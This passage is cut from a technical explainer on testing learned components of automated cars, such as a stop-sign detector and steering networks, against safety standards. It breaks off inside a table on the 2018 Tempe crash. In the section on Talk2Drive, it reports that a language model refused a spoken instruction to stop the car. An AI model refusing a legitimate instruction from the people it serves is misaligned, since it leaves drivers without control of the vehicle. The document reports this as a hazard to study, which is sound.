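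Synthetic rain needs a similar comparison. In the BSI example, people inspect a random sample of the generated images to check that they are relevant and accurate, which would catch absurd ones. Mozumder and colleagues found that a generator without fine-tuning produced cars driving the wrong way and changed the height of the camera. But people may not notice small differences that affect a neural network, or that the generator has left out features such as drops on the windscreen.

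The team could photograph a set of signs in dry weather and again in heavy rain, then add synthetic rain to the dry photographs. If the detector missed 10% of signs in real rain and 2% in synthetic rain, the synthetic images would be too easy, and passing a test on them would be little evidence that the detector works in real rain. If the rates matched across several levels of rain, the team could reasonably use synthetic images to fill in the rarer combinations. It would still need some images of real rain, but far fewer than a million.

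The comparison should use images that the developers didn't train on. The team in the example used synthetic images to fill gaps in its development data and also used altered images for verification. If both sets came from the same generator, the detector could have learned to cope with rain as that generator draws it. Hawkins requires people outside the development team to create the verification set, but those people would also need a different method of producing rain, or real photographs.

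Training and test sets of real photographs can overlap too. In the example, the developers set aside 20% of the images of each class for internal testing. If the pool contains several pictures of the same physical sign, a random split would put some in training and others in the test, and the detector would look better than it is. The developers can avoid this by splitting the images by place, so that all pictures of one junction stay in the same set.

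### Conditions that nobody listed

The BSI table leaves out snow, dirt on the lens, temporary signs and the distance to the sign, so a team can cover all 1,728 combinations and still miss them. Hawkins describes the list as simplified, but a longer one would still have gaps, and coverage measures only how much of the list the team has tested.

To extend the list of conditions methodically, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests reviewing failures of earlier and similar systems, existing lists of hazards, users' knowledge of the domain, and exceptional cases from early trials. Adding a condition requires few extra tests if the team covers only pairs. For example, adding distance with four levels would raise the number of full combinations from 1,728 to 6,912, but the minimum number of tests to cover all pairs would stay at 16.

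Random sampling can estimate how much the list of conditions misses. For example, the team could pick 1,000 stop-sign approaches at random from real driving and count those with an important condition that isn't on the list. If reviewers find 12, about 1.2% of approaches fall outside the coverage claim. If they find none, the team can be 95% confident that the share is no more than 0.3%.

That is reassuring for a requirement of 95%, but much less so for the illustrative limit of 1 lost sign in 20,000 derived earlier. If the detector failed in every unlisted condition, a share of 1 in 330 could mean 60 times as many lost signs as the limit allows. Ruling this out by review alone would take about 59,900 approaches without unlisted conditions, the same number as a direct test of the limit. A direct test on random approaches has the advantage that its sample includes unlisted conditions whether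 or not anyone recognises them.

Both methods work only for the roads, seasons and hours from which the sample came. A random sample of daytime drives contains no rainy nights, however large it is. For a strict limit, the team therefore needs designed tests for known dangerous conditions and random samples from the whole ODD to cover unknown ones. It also has to keep sampling after the car goes on sale, because new kinds of signs and roadworks will appear.

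## Which properties of a learned model must the tests cover?

Two stop-sign detectors could each find 590 of the signs in the same 606 test images. But if someone darkens the images by an amount too small to notice, one detector might miss a fifth of the signs it had found. The original test doesn't reveal this difference because it contains only one picture of each sign and no near copies.

Neural networks are highly nonlinear, so small changes can have large effects. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) explains that a large enough network is powerful because it can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs, but that this also makes it hard to guarantee similar outputs for similar inputs. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 accepts accuracy as a sign of quality but says it is generally not enough for functional safety.

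The standards therefore add AI properties to the functional requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers using ISO/PAS 8800 derive the requirements on an AI system from its functions, allocated safety requirements, input space, safety analyses and failures seen in operation, and also from AI safety properties. MLR2 in the BSI example is based on such a property, because it adds robustness to the score that MLR1 requires. Under TR 5469, developers choose desirable properties for each stage of building the model, break each property into topics, and then select methods and acceptance criteria for each topic.

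### Two lists of properties

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, summarise the model-related properties in ISO/PAS 8800. TR 5469 names seven properties in its example of a car's camera network. Only two appear in both lists:

| Property | Question for the stop-sign detector | Listed in |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Do small changes to an image change the result? | Both |
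| Generalisation | Does it find signs in places that were not in its training data? | Both |
| Reliability | Does it behave as intended consistently? | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Predictability | Can people make sound assumptions about its output? | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Bias and fairness | Does it do systematically worse in some groups of cases? | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Specifiability | Can anyone specify how a stop sign looks in an image? | TR 5469 |
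| Interpretability | Can people see how it reaches a result? | TR 5469 |
| Domain shift | Do the images on the road resemble the training data? | TR 5469 |
| Diversity | Do redundant networks differ enough to avoid the same errors? | TR 5469 |
| Confidence | How far can the car trust the detector's confidence scores? | TR 5469 |

The difference is probably smaller than the table suggests. Pavlitska and colleagues leave interpretability out of their summary of TR 5469, so their summary of ISO/PAS 8800 may have gaps too. The ISO/PAS 8800 summary doesn't mention value alignment. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard defines value alignment as behaviour in line with human values and the intent people expect of the system.

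Neither list is meant to be universal. TR 5469 lets developers choose properties case by case, and its example of a warehouse robot drops generalisation and adds verifiability. ISO took the properties in ISO/PAS 8800 from a longer general list in ISO/IEC 22989. ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, so its list may change.

Standards define these properties inconsistently. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found that two standards documents treat reliability as part of robustness, while a third treats robustness as part of reliability. Four properties are particularly important for the stop-sign detector: robustness, generalisation, calibrated confidence and behaviour outside the operational design domain.

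### Robustness to natural change

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) defines performance robustness as the ability to keep operating safely under expected variations and disturbances. A useful measure is the largest disturbance at which the component still meets its requirement. Testers find it by increasing a disturbance to labelled images in steps and recalculating the score at each step. The learned component is the lowest level for this test, because pre-processing that evens out the light could reduce or worsen the disturbance.

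The haze test in which Hawkins's chosen model kept the required mAP of 0.90 up to a perturbation of 0.5 was of this kind. It used DeepCert, a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues published in 2021. DeepCert mixes each pixel with a fixed fog colour:

hazy pixel = (1 − *ε*) × original pixel + *ε* × fog colour.

If the BSI example uses this formula, a perturbation of 0.5 means that each pixel is half fog. How dense the real fog would be depends on the camera's distance from the sign. In uniform fog, the share of a sign's light that reaches a camera *d* metres away is *e*^(−*βd*), where *β* is the density of the fog, so *ε* = 1 − *e*^(−*βd*). Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of the light gets through, which makes *β* roughly 3 divided by the visibility. A perturbation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a visibility of about 4.3 times the distance to the sign.

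For a sign 80 metres away, the tested limit of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. If the visibility is 100 metres, the perturbation for the same sign is about 0.91, well beyond the limit, and it doesn't fall to 0.5 until the car is 23 metres from the sign. The car in the earlier example needed 60 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so it would overrun the stop line. Even if it braked immediately, it could stop within 23 metres only if it was travelling at about 45 km/h or less.

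The conversion is approximate. DeepCert's formula fades the sign and everything behind it equally, but real fog fades distant objects more. The formula also leaves out headlight glare and water on the lens. The team would need photographs of signs in fog of measured visibility to check whether the detector's score falls at the predicted point.

Hawkins also sets the goal that the component should be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The haze score alone isn't enough to confirm this. Testing it would require people to look for signs in the same images, for about as long as a driver would have.

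### Tests and proofs

DeepCert combines testing with formal verification. It tests a network by adding more and more haze to an image to find the level at which the network's answer changes. For formal verification, it uses a program called a solver to try to prove that no level of haze up to a chosen limit changes the answer. If the solver finds a level that does, it returns the altered image as a counterexample for developers to inspect.

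Suppose a network labels an image "stop sign" as long as that label's score exceeds the next-best score. The margin between the two scores is 1 for haze levels from 0 to 0.25, falls in a straight line to −0.25 at 0.375, then rises in a straight line back to 1 at 0.5. A tester who tries only 0, 0.25 and 0.5 gets a margin of 1 each time and passes the image. A solver that checks each straight section finds the failure around 0.375.

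This is possible because many networks consist of units that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs. Once the solver has fixed which of the two each unit outputs, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. However, each unit can double the number of cases, so proofs for large networks may take too long.

For haze, a tester could try more levels, because there is only one number to vary. That doesn't work when every pixel can change separately. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels contains 2,700 numbers, and trying just a high and a low value for each would take more than 10⁸¹² images, so only a proof can cover them all.

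The proof applies only to the region around one image. Proving that haze doesn't change the labels of 1,000 photographed signs doesn't guarantee the same for the next one, so the team still needs enough varied photographs to generalise from. Any error in the formula for haze also carries over into the proof.

DeepCert was designed for image classifiers, which give a whole image one label, while the component in the BSI example also has to draw boxes. The haze result is a mAP, which averages over many images and depends on where the boxes are, so it is best read as test evidence, even though DeepCert can also produce proofs.

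ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness, and a draft third part covers statistical methods. In TR 5469's examples, higher-level requirements take more effort. Developers can meet low-level requirements with general precautions in training, such as cross-validation. Middle-level requirements add a search for inputs designed to fool the model, and high-level requirements add numerical or formal analysis, such as calculating how far an input can change before the model's result changes.

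### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model fail, often so slightly that people can't see the difference. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition notes that the models most affected by such inputs usually tolerate random noise well. Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand attacks.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 2,700 numbers in a small image, with weights of equal size. Random changes to the numbers largely cancel out, so their typical combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of changes. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that none cancel, which moves the score about 52 times as far as random changes of the same size typically would.

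Testers look for such changes with a gradient-based search, which calculates how each pixel affects the score and alters the image accordingly. The measure is the smallest change that fools the detector. If a search fools it by changing pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255, and a proof shows that no change of up to 2 levels can, the smallest change for that image lies between 2 and 8 levels. A failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, because a better search might find one. TR 5469 cites two published defences, MagNet and Defense-GAN, that later failed in some scenarios.

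The search for adversarial inputs can run on the model file, but an attack on a car usually has to pass through the camera, so the team also needs tests on printed or physical signs, including signs with stickers. Keeping the model secret is weak protection because adversarial inputs made for one network often work on others. How much protection is appropriate depends on who might attack and who could be harmed. TR 5469 allows developers to omit protection in some cases where attackers could harm only themselves, but an attack on a car on a public road could also harm other people.

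### Checking results without labels

Metamorphic testing, which checks relations between outputs, makes it possible to test robustness on unlabelled images. These relations would suit the stop-sign detector:

| Change to the frame | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Make the frame slightly darker | Same sign, same box |
| Shift the frame 20 pixels to the right | The box moves 20 pixels to the right |
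| Halve the frame's width and height | The box halves in width and height |
| Paint over the sign | The detection disappears |

If a relation fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. If the team darkens 10,000 unlabelled frames and the results differ in 400, someone has to inspect those 400 frames instead of labelling all 10,000.

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) applied this method to three networks that steer a car from camera images. They added synthetic rain, fog and other changes to the images, and checked whether the steering angle stayed within a tolerance of the original, since several angles can be safe. They found thousands of cases that exceeded the tolerance, although the number depends on the tolerance they chose.

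Metamorphic testing can reveal inconsistency but can't estimate a miss rate, because a detector that misses a sign in both the original frame and a darkened copy passes the test. It also depends on correctly specifying how a change to the input should affect the output. For example, mirroring a frame reverses the lettering on a stop sign, so a detector that rejects the mirrored sign may be right.

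### Generalisation to unseen data

Generalisation is how well a model performs on new data from its intended domain. A common measure is the gap between its error rates on training data and on unseen data. For safety, the error rate on unseen data matters more, because a detector that missed 10% of signs in both sets would have no gap but still fail SR1.

The measured miss rate depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. A detector might miss 0.5% of signs in its training images, 2% in other photographs from the same towns, and 6% in towns it has never seen. Only the last rate exceeds the 5% limit. The team can measure it by keeping all images from several towns out of training and testing the detector on them. They can run this test on the learned component alone.

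In cross-validation, developers divide the data into, say, five parts and train five models, each time leaving out a different part for testing. This shows whether the training method gives stable results. However, none of the five models is necessarily the one that will go into the car, so the final model needs its own test.

Choosing between models can also make generalisation look better than it is. In the BSI example, the developers train many candidates and compare them on the same internal test data. Suppose 50 candidates each have a true miss rate of 5%, and the test has 300 images. Each should miss about 15 signs. If their errors were independent, the luckiest would probably miss about 7, an apparent rate of 2.3%. In practice the candidates' errors would overlap, which would reduce the effect, but the winning score would still tend to be too good. This is one reason the verification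 set must be separate.

Hawkins acknowledges that YOLO detectors generalise poorly in open environments such as public roads. The developers in his example used training techniques meant to improve performance, and started from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. These choices may help the detector generalise, but the developers can find out how much only by testing it on images from new places.

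### Calibration of stated confidence

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of all the boxes that it labels "stop sign" with 90% confidence, about 90% should contain a stop sign. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the detections into *M* groups with similar confidence and calculate

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |*acc*ₘ − *conf*ₘ|,

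where *n* is the total number of detections, *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*, *acc*ₘ is the share of those that are correct, and *conf*ₘ is their average confidence. These figures are invented:

| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 92% | 3 points |
| 75% | 300 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 100 | 35% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points. The detector is overconfident in every group.

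Like other averages, the ECE can hide dangerous cases. Of the 600 detections in the top row, 60 might come from foggy frames, with only 24 of them correct. The detector would then be right 40% of the time in fog while reporting 95% confidence. About 98% of the other 540 detections would be correct, which would hide the problem in the average. The team should therefore calculate the error separately for each dangerous condition.

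The ECE also excludes signs that the detector misses, because a missed sign has no box and no score. A detector could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still miss half of all stop signs.

Testers can measure calibration on the learned component, using its final boxes, but whether calibration makes the car safer depends on the planner. Better calibration has no effect if the planner ignores the scores. If a missed stop sign is nine times as harmful as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the chance of a sign is above 10%. A planner can apply that rule to the scores only if signs are present in about 10% of the cases scored 10%.

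Combining frames can also spoil calibration. Suppose the detector reports a stop sign with 60% confidence in each of three frames, and that score is accurate for each one. If the object database treats the frames as independent, it calculates a 6.4% chance that all three are wrong (0.4³). But the same advertising board could fool the detector in all three, so the chance may still be 40%. The team must therefore also check the calibration of the database's output.

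### Inputs outside the operational design domain

Outside its ODD, a detector may not be required to find signs, but its output must not mislead the rest of the car. In thick fog it may return no boxes, which is also the correct output for a road with no signs. The component therefore needs a way to signal that its output is unreliable, such as a monitor that flags unusual frames.

To test the monitor, the team mixes ordinary frames with frames from outside the ODD, such as images of snow or images taken with a covered lens. The team then measures the share of outside frames that the monitor flags and the share of ordinary frames that it flags by mistake.

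Suppose the monitor catches 95% of outside frames and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and 1 frame in 1,000 is an outside frame. In 100,000 frames, the monitor would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. At 10 frames a second, that is a false alarm about every 10 seconds. A car that stopped for every alarm would be unusable, so the alarm would have to depend on several frames.

Many monitors compare frames with the training data, which is not the same as checking whether the car is inside its ODD. A rainy night may be inside the ODD even if the training set has no rainy nights. A sunny motorway may be outside a town shuttle's ODD but resemble the training data, so the shuttle may need its map position to recognise the motorway.

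The data a model receives can also become less like its training data after deployment. TR 5469 calls this data drift and gives seasonal changes and replacement sensors as causes. A monitor that passed its tests with the original camera would need retesting with a new one.

The lowest level at which the team can test the monitor is the learned component, including the pre-processing that rejects unusable frames. The team has to test the response to an alarm at a higher level, because the component can't slow the car down. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes treating a runtime monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, with records that link each alarm to a safety goal. This makes the monitor easier to audit, but the team still has to show that the car responds safely.

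### Neuron coverage

Because code coverage reveals so little about a neural network, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons, the units inside the network, instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons.

If a test set activates 600 of a network's 1,000 neurons, its neuron coverage is 60%. Tests that activate the other 400 might reveal behaviour that the first set didn't.

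Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets. Their program altered inputs both to activate neurons that earlier inputs hadn't and to make similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors. Images from different classes also activated more neurons than images from one class, which suggests that neuron coverage reflects the variety of the inputs. But because the program was also searching for disagreements, the errors don't show that tests with higher coverage find more faults.

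In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues reported preliminary experiments which suggested that the search for adversarial inputs, rather than the coverage, explained the faults found in earlier work. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test sets while deliberately increasing coverage. The sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and produced a more biased mix of predictions.

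*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2023) compared several coverage measures with a measure of how different the test images were from one another, and found that diversity was the better guide to faults. Research on coverage measures has continued, and Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) responded to the weaknesses of neuron coverage with a new measure based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed.

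The negative results are more convincing, because they separate coverage from the search for errors. A plausible explanation for them is that activating a neuron once reveals little, since it usually contributes to many results, both right and wrong. By contrast, running a line of code for the first time may expose a mistake in it.

Neuron coverage had not become an accepted measure of test adequacy by 2025. Skoglund and colleagues list seven examples of test methods for AI systems, including gradient-based search, statistical testing and robustness testing, but not neuron coverage. TR 5469 also warns that white-box methods, which use a program's internal structure, are less effective for AI. A team can still use neuron coverage to find unusual inputs, but high coverage is not a good reason to stop testing.

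### Properties of the larger system

Some properties, such as response time, cannot be measured meaningfully on the model alone because they depend on the car's computer and its other software.

Feakins and colleagues measured response times in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that uses a language model to turn spoken commands into driving instructions. They gave four models the same 30 spoken commands and tested the whole chain from speech to action instead of its separate parts. Some models responded in less than 0.1 seconds, while some that do better at other tasks took many seconds. At 72 km/h, a car travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second and 100 metres in five seconds.

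One model also refused an instruction to stop. A tester could observe the refusal by running the model alone, but could not judge it without knowing what the car was doing. A refusal that is intended behaviour in a general-purpose chatbot can be a hazard in a moving car. The experiment used a laptop microphone in favourable conditions, and Feakins and colleagues intended it to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen.

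## Do component test results predict how the whole system behaves?

A car can run stop lines even if its stop-sign detector passes all its own tests. Most experiments on this problem have used a different component, a neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. Researchers first test the network offline (isolated and open-loop) by comparing its steering angles with those in a recorded drive. They then test it online (integrated and closed-loop) by letting it steer a car, usually in a simulator. Good offline results for these networks are weak evidence that they will drive well.

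### Ranking networks by their offline error

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They calculated each network's error on recordings of an automated expert driver, then tested it on 25 trips through a town that wasn't in its training data. The networks only steered, while the expert controlled the throttle and brakes.

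Among the half of the networks with the best offline scores, the correlation between mean squared error and the share of trips completed was 0.39, ignoring the sign, so differences in error accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed had made a large steering error in a bend, too briefly to change its average much.

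Codevilla and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.77 by adding test views from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. These cameras show roughly what a car sees after it has drifted off course, so the test includes situations from which the network has to recover. It also helped to measure thresholded relative error, the share of frames in which the error exceeds a set fraction of the correct angle. In 10 of 12 comparisons between networks, the network that scored best on this measure also drove best, compared with 6 of 12 for mean squared error.

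Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with newer networks and harder traffic. Their 82 models controlled speed as well as steering and drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score multiplied the share of a route completed by a penalty for infractions such as collisions and ignored stop signs. The measures that had done well in 2018 did worse:

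| Offline measure | Correlation with trips completed (Codevilla and colleagues) | Correlation with driving score (Aich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, forward camera | 0.39 | – |
| Mean absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 | – |
| Left, right or straight on (wrong choices) | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Mean squared error, with side cameras | 0.77 | – |
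| Error weighted by uncertainty | – | 0.69 |

They proposed the last measure themselves. They run the network several times on each image, with some of its units switched off at random, and treat the variance of the outputs as its uncertainty. The measure gives more weight to errors on high-variance images because the car is most likely to fail in rare or difficult scenes. When they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80.

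That helps in choosing which networks to test online, but it is too weak to replace the online test. Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Aich and colleagues also optimised the weights in their measure, so it may do less well on networks they didn't use. The 82 models include the same networks at different stages of training and with some units disabled, so they aren't 82 independent designs. In outdoor drives with a small remote-controlled car, plain error in steering and throttle correlated better with the driving score than the weighted error did.

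### Comparing failures one by one

A correlation across many networks doesn't show whether an offline test would have caught a particular failure. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online results scenario by scenario. They used three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, trained on real road images from a competition. On the competition's test images, the networks' steering errors averaged between about 0.9 and 1.4 degrees.

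For the comparison, they generated 90 driving scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. The scenarios varied 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather and speed, and covered every pair of values. Each network went through two tests in each scenario:

- Offline, it processed images from a drive in which the simulator had calculated the correct steering angles. It failed if its mean absolute error was 2.5 degrees or more.
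- Online, it steered the simulated car. It failed if the car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Passed both | Failed online only | Failed offline only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 |

The offline tests missed 150 of the 224 online failures (67%), but 74 of the 76 offline failures also failed online. Ul Haq and colleagues write in their abstract that large offline errors "always" led to severe violations, which overlooks the two exceptions. Both were close to the thresholds, and the researchers attribute them to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough.

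The networks failed online in 83% of all scenarios, so even an alarm raised at random would have been right 83% of the time. The online failure rate was 97% in scenarios where a network had failed offline, and still 77% where it had passed. A failed offline test was therefore a fairly good reason to reject a network in that scenario, but a pass was almost useless as a reason to accept it.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which offline and online tests would agree, so that a team could skip the online test. The search took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule that predicted agreement was right more than 71% of the time, and the rules differed between networks. On curved roads, for example, the two tests agreed in about 5% of Autumn's scenarios and about 55% of Chauffeur's.

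### How small errors become large ones

The usual explanation is that small steering errors accumulate when the network drives, whereas in an offline test each error ends with its frame.

A simple calculation shows why the average error can't capture this. If a car travels at speed *v* with its front wheels turned by a small constant error *δ*, in radians, its distance off course after time *t* is about

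*y* = *v*²*t*²*δ* / 2*L*,

where *L* is the distance between its front and rear axles. Take a car with *L* = 2.7 metres travelling at 30 km/h for four seconds, with a steering command 10 times a second. Suppose the network makes no further correction:

| Steering errors over 40 frames | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Distance off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° to the left in every frame | 0.5° | 0.25 | 1.8 m |
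| 0.5° to the left and right in alternate frames | 0.5° | 0.25 | 4.5 cm |
| 10° to the left in one frame, 10° to the right in the next, then none | 0.5° | 5 | 4.5 cm |

All three networks have the same mean absolute error, but only one leaves its lane. Mean squared error is even more misleading here, because it is 20 times higher for the harmless jerk than for the steady drift. The jerk would affect a real car even less than the table suggests, since the wheels can't turn 10 degrees in a tenth of a second. The same error could cause a crash if it happened in a bend and wasn't corrected in the next frame.

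The 2.5-degree limit in the offline test was probably too high for the same reason. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that would take a car a metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That calculation fits a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off its heading. But if the angle refers to the front wheels, the car turns for as long as the error lasts. A constant error of 2.5 degrees would then take it about 4 metres off course, and an error of only 0.6 degrees would take it one metre off. In one scenario where the results disagreed, the network's error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit to 1.25 degrees changed the counts but not the conclusion, but that limit is still about twice the 0.6-degree error that would take the car a metre off course.

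Error accumulation is only part of the explanation. Codevilla and colleagues tried a measure that adds up errors over successive frames, taking their direction into account, but it predicted driving no better than plain absolute error. One likely reason is that their basic recordings showed only an expert's view from the correct position, so they couldn't show whether a network that had drifted to the left would steer back. A network that recovers well can drive safely despite a small bias, but one trained without views from the wrong position may steer further off the road.

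### A replication that found agreement

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the first version of Ul Haq and colleagues' study, which covered only Autumn and Chauffeur. They argued that averaging the error over a whole drive had hidden the failures. If a car drives well for a minute and then leaves the road, the good frames greatly outnumber the bad ones.

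They trained new versions of the two networks to follow an 11-metre indoor track, both in a simulator and with a remote-controlled car. To make the networks fail, they corrupted the camera images with effects such as fog, noise and blur. They calculated the offline error over only the three seconds, or 63 frames, before the car left the track. They took the correct steering angle for each frame from the label of the most similar image in the training data. Each network had 18 failing and 18 normal scenarios.

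| Network and car | Failures missed offline | False alarms offline | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Autumn, physical | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Chauffeur, physical | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

Averaging over the whole drive instead, as the original study did, made the offline test miss 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. Much of the disagreement between the offline test and the simulation therefore comes from the choice of frames.

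The result is important but doesn't mean that an offline test could have predicted the failures. Stocco and colleagues knew which three seconds to examine because the car had already left the track. The images also came from the failing drive, whereas an ordinary test set contains images from someone else's good driving. Corrupted images may produce larger errors than the slow drift in the original study. The 18 normal scenarios for each network came from a single lap, so they provide little evidence about false alarms elsewhere.

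The false alarms do help to explain disagreement in the other direction, where the offline test reported large errors but the car stayed on the track. In one case, the network began to turn left a few frames before the human driver did. In another, it steered harder than the driver through a right-hand bend. The offline test counted both as errors because it treated the human's angle as the only correct one.

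### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

The same problem affects detectors. A car does not need to react to a stop sign facing a side road, but an ordinary recall score counts missing that sign the same as missing the one ahead.

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, runs twice on the same scene, once with the true positions of the objects and once with the detector's output, and the score depends on how much the two plans differ. Missing the sign ahead would change the plan from braking to driving on, so the detector would receive a large penalty, while missing the side-road sign would bring no penalty. People with no special training agreed with these scores significantly more often than with the standard ones.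 This suggests the scores match common-sense judgements of what matters, although it isn't evidence about crashes.

The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that results are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that developers must verify that planner before using it for scoring. A detector that never found a stop sign would get a perfect score from a planner that ignored them. Even a good planner can mask errors that would affect a later version. A carmaker can use planner-based scores to decide which errors to fix first, but it still needs fixed requirements for the detector. Otherwise, a planner update could change the detector's result even if the detector stayed the same.

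### What this means for isolated tests

Ul Haq and colleagues rightly conclude that online testing is preferable for steering networks, but this doesn't imply that isolated tests are a poor way to test learned components in general.

The offline tests in these studies mostly measured average error, and nobody had derived the pass mark from a hazard as Hawkins did for the stop-sign detector. A better offline requirement for the steering network in the example would limit the average error in one direction, left or right, to 0.28 degrees over any four seconds. A constant error of that size would take the car about a metre off course in that time. This requirement would reject the steady drift in the table and accept the two harmless patterns. The test data would also need images from off-course positions, to test whether the network could steer back. These changes would make the isolated test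 far more informative, but it still couldn't reproduce the exact sequence of images that the network's own steering would create.

Feedback is also much stronger in a steering network than in a detector. Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing to be sufficient for a network that only warns the driver, because its output doesn't change the next image. The stop-sign detector is similar until the car brakes. Codevilla and colleagues note that testing perception separately has been "extremely fruitful" for cars built from distinct modules, but that it doesn't apply to a network that turns images straight into steering commands.

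A detector's errors also accumulate when it misses an object in several frames in a row. But these misses affect the object database, not the camera images, so a team can measure them offline by testing on whole video sequences.

No offline score can replace driving tests for a steering network. The studies contain little direct evidence about detectors. They give good reason to distrust a detector's average score over single frames, but they don't justify dropping requirements on the component. For both kinds of component, a clear offline failure is worth fixing before running a system test. *Mind the Gap!* similarly describes engineers using model-level tests to find badly trained models.

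### What integration tests have to check

A detector that meets its requirements in isolation can still fail in the car because of how the other software uses it. Integration tests check for faults in the connections between components, so they can be effective even if there are far fewer of them than component tests.

Two components can pass their own tests but fail together because they use different data formats. The detector might describe a box by its corners, while the object database uses its centre, width and height. A sign with corners at (600, 300) and (620, 320) is 20 pixels wide, but the database would read it as 620 pixels wide. Engineers can catch this by running a few hundred recorded frames through both the development software and the car's own software and comparing the results at each step. This also reveals differences in pre-processing, such as how images are resized.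 The frames need no labels, because the test checks only whether the two results match, not whether they are correct.

Delays can cause errors even when the car processes every frame. At 72 km/h, a car travels 4 metres in 0.2 seconds. If a detection takes that long to reach the database and has no record of when the camera took the image, the database will place the sign 4 metres too far away. The requirement in the example allows an error of 1.2 metres, which the car covers in 0.06 seconds. The team therefore has to check that each detection includes the correct image time and that the database corrects for the car's movement. It should repeat the test with the car's computer under full load, when delays are longest.

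Developers often compress a network by storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster on the car's computer. This can change which signs the network misses, even if the total stays about the same. Suppose the original network misses 30 of 1,000 signs and the compressed one misses 32, but only 20 of the misses are the same. The compressed network then misses 12 signs that the original found, and if most of those are small and distant, the car may detect signs too late. The team should test the compressed network on the car's own hardware, compare its results with the original's sign by sign, look for patterns in the new misses, and repeat the robustness and calibration tests. Results from the original network apply to the compressed one only as far as this comparison supports it.

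The rest of the car must also handle uncertain outputs sensibly. Testers can check this without the real detector. They can write a sequence of outputs by hand in which the confidence hovers around the cut-off or the label changes from frame to frame, feed it to the database, and see what the car does.

Finally, the assembled car has to meet its own safety goals. It must stop at the line, and it mustn't brake hard on an empty road. Testing the whole car against these goals can reveal that every part met its requirements but that those requirements weren't enough to make the car safe.

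### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done in its 2019 report. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
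|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 seconds | Unknown object | None |
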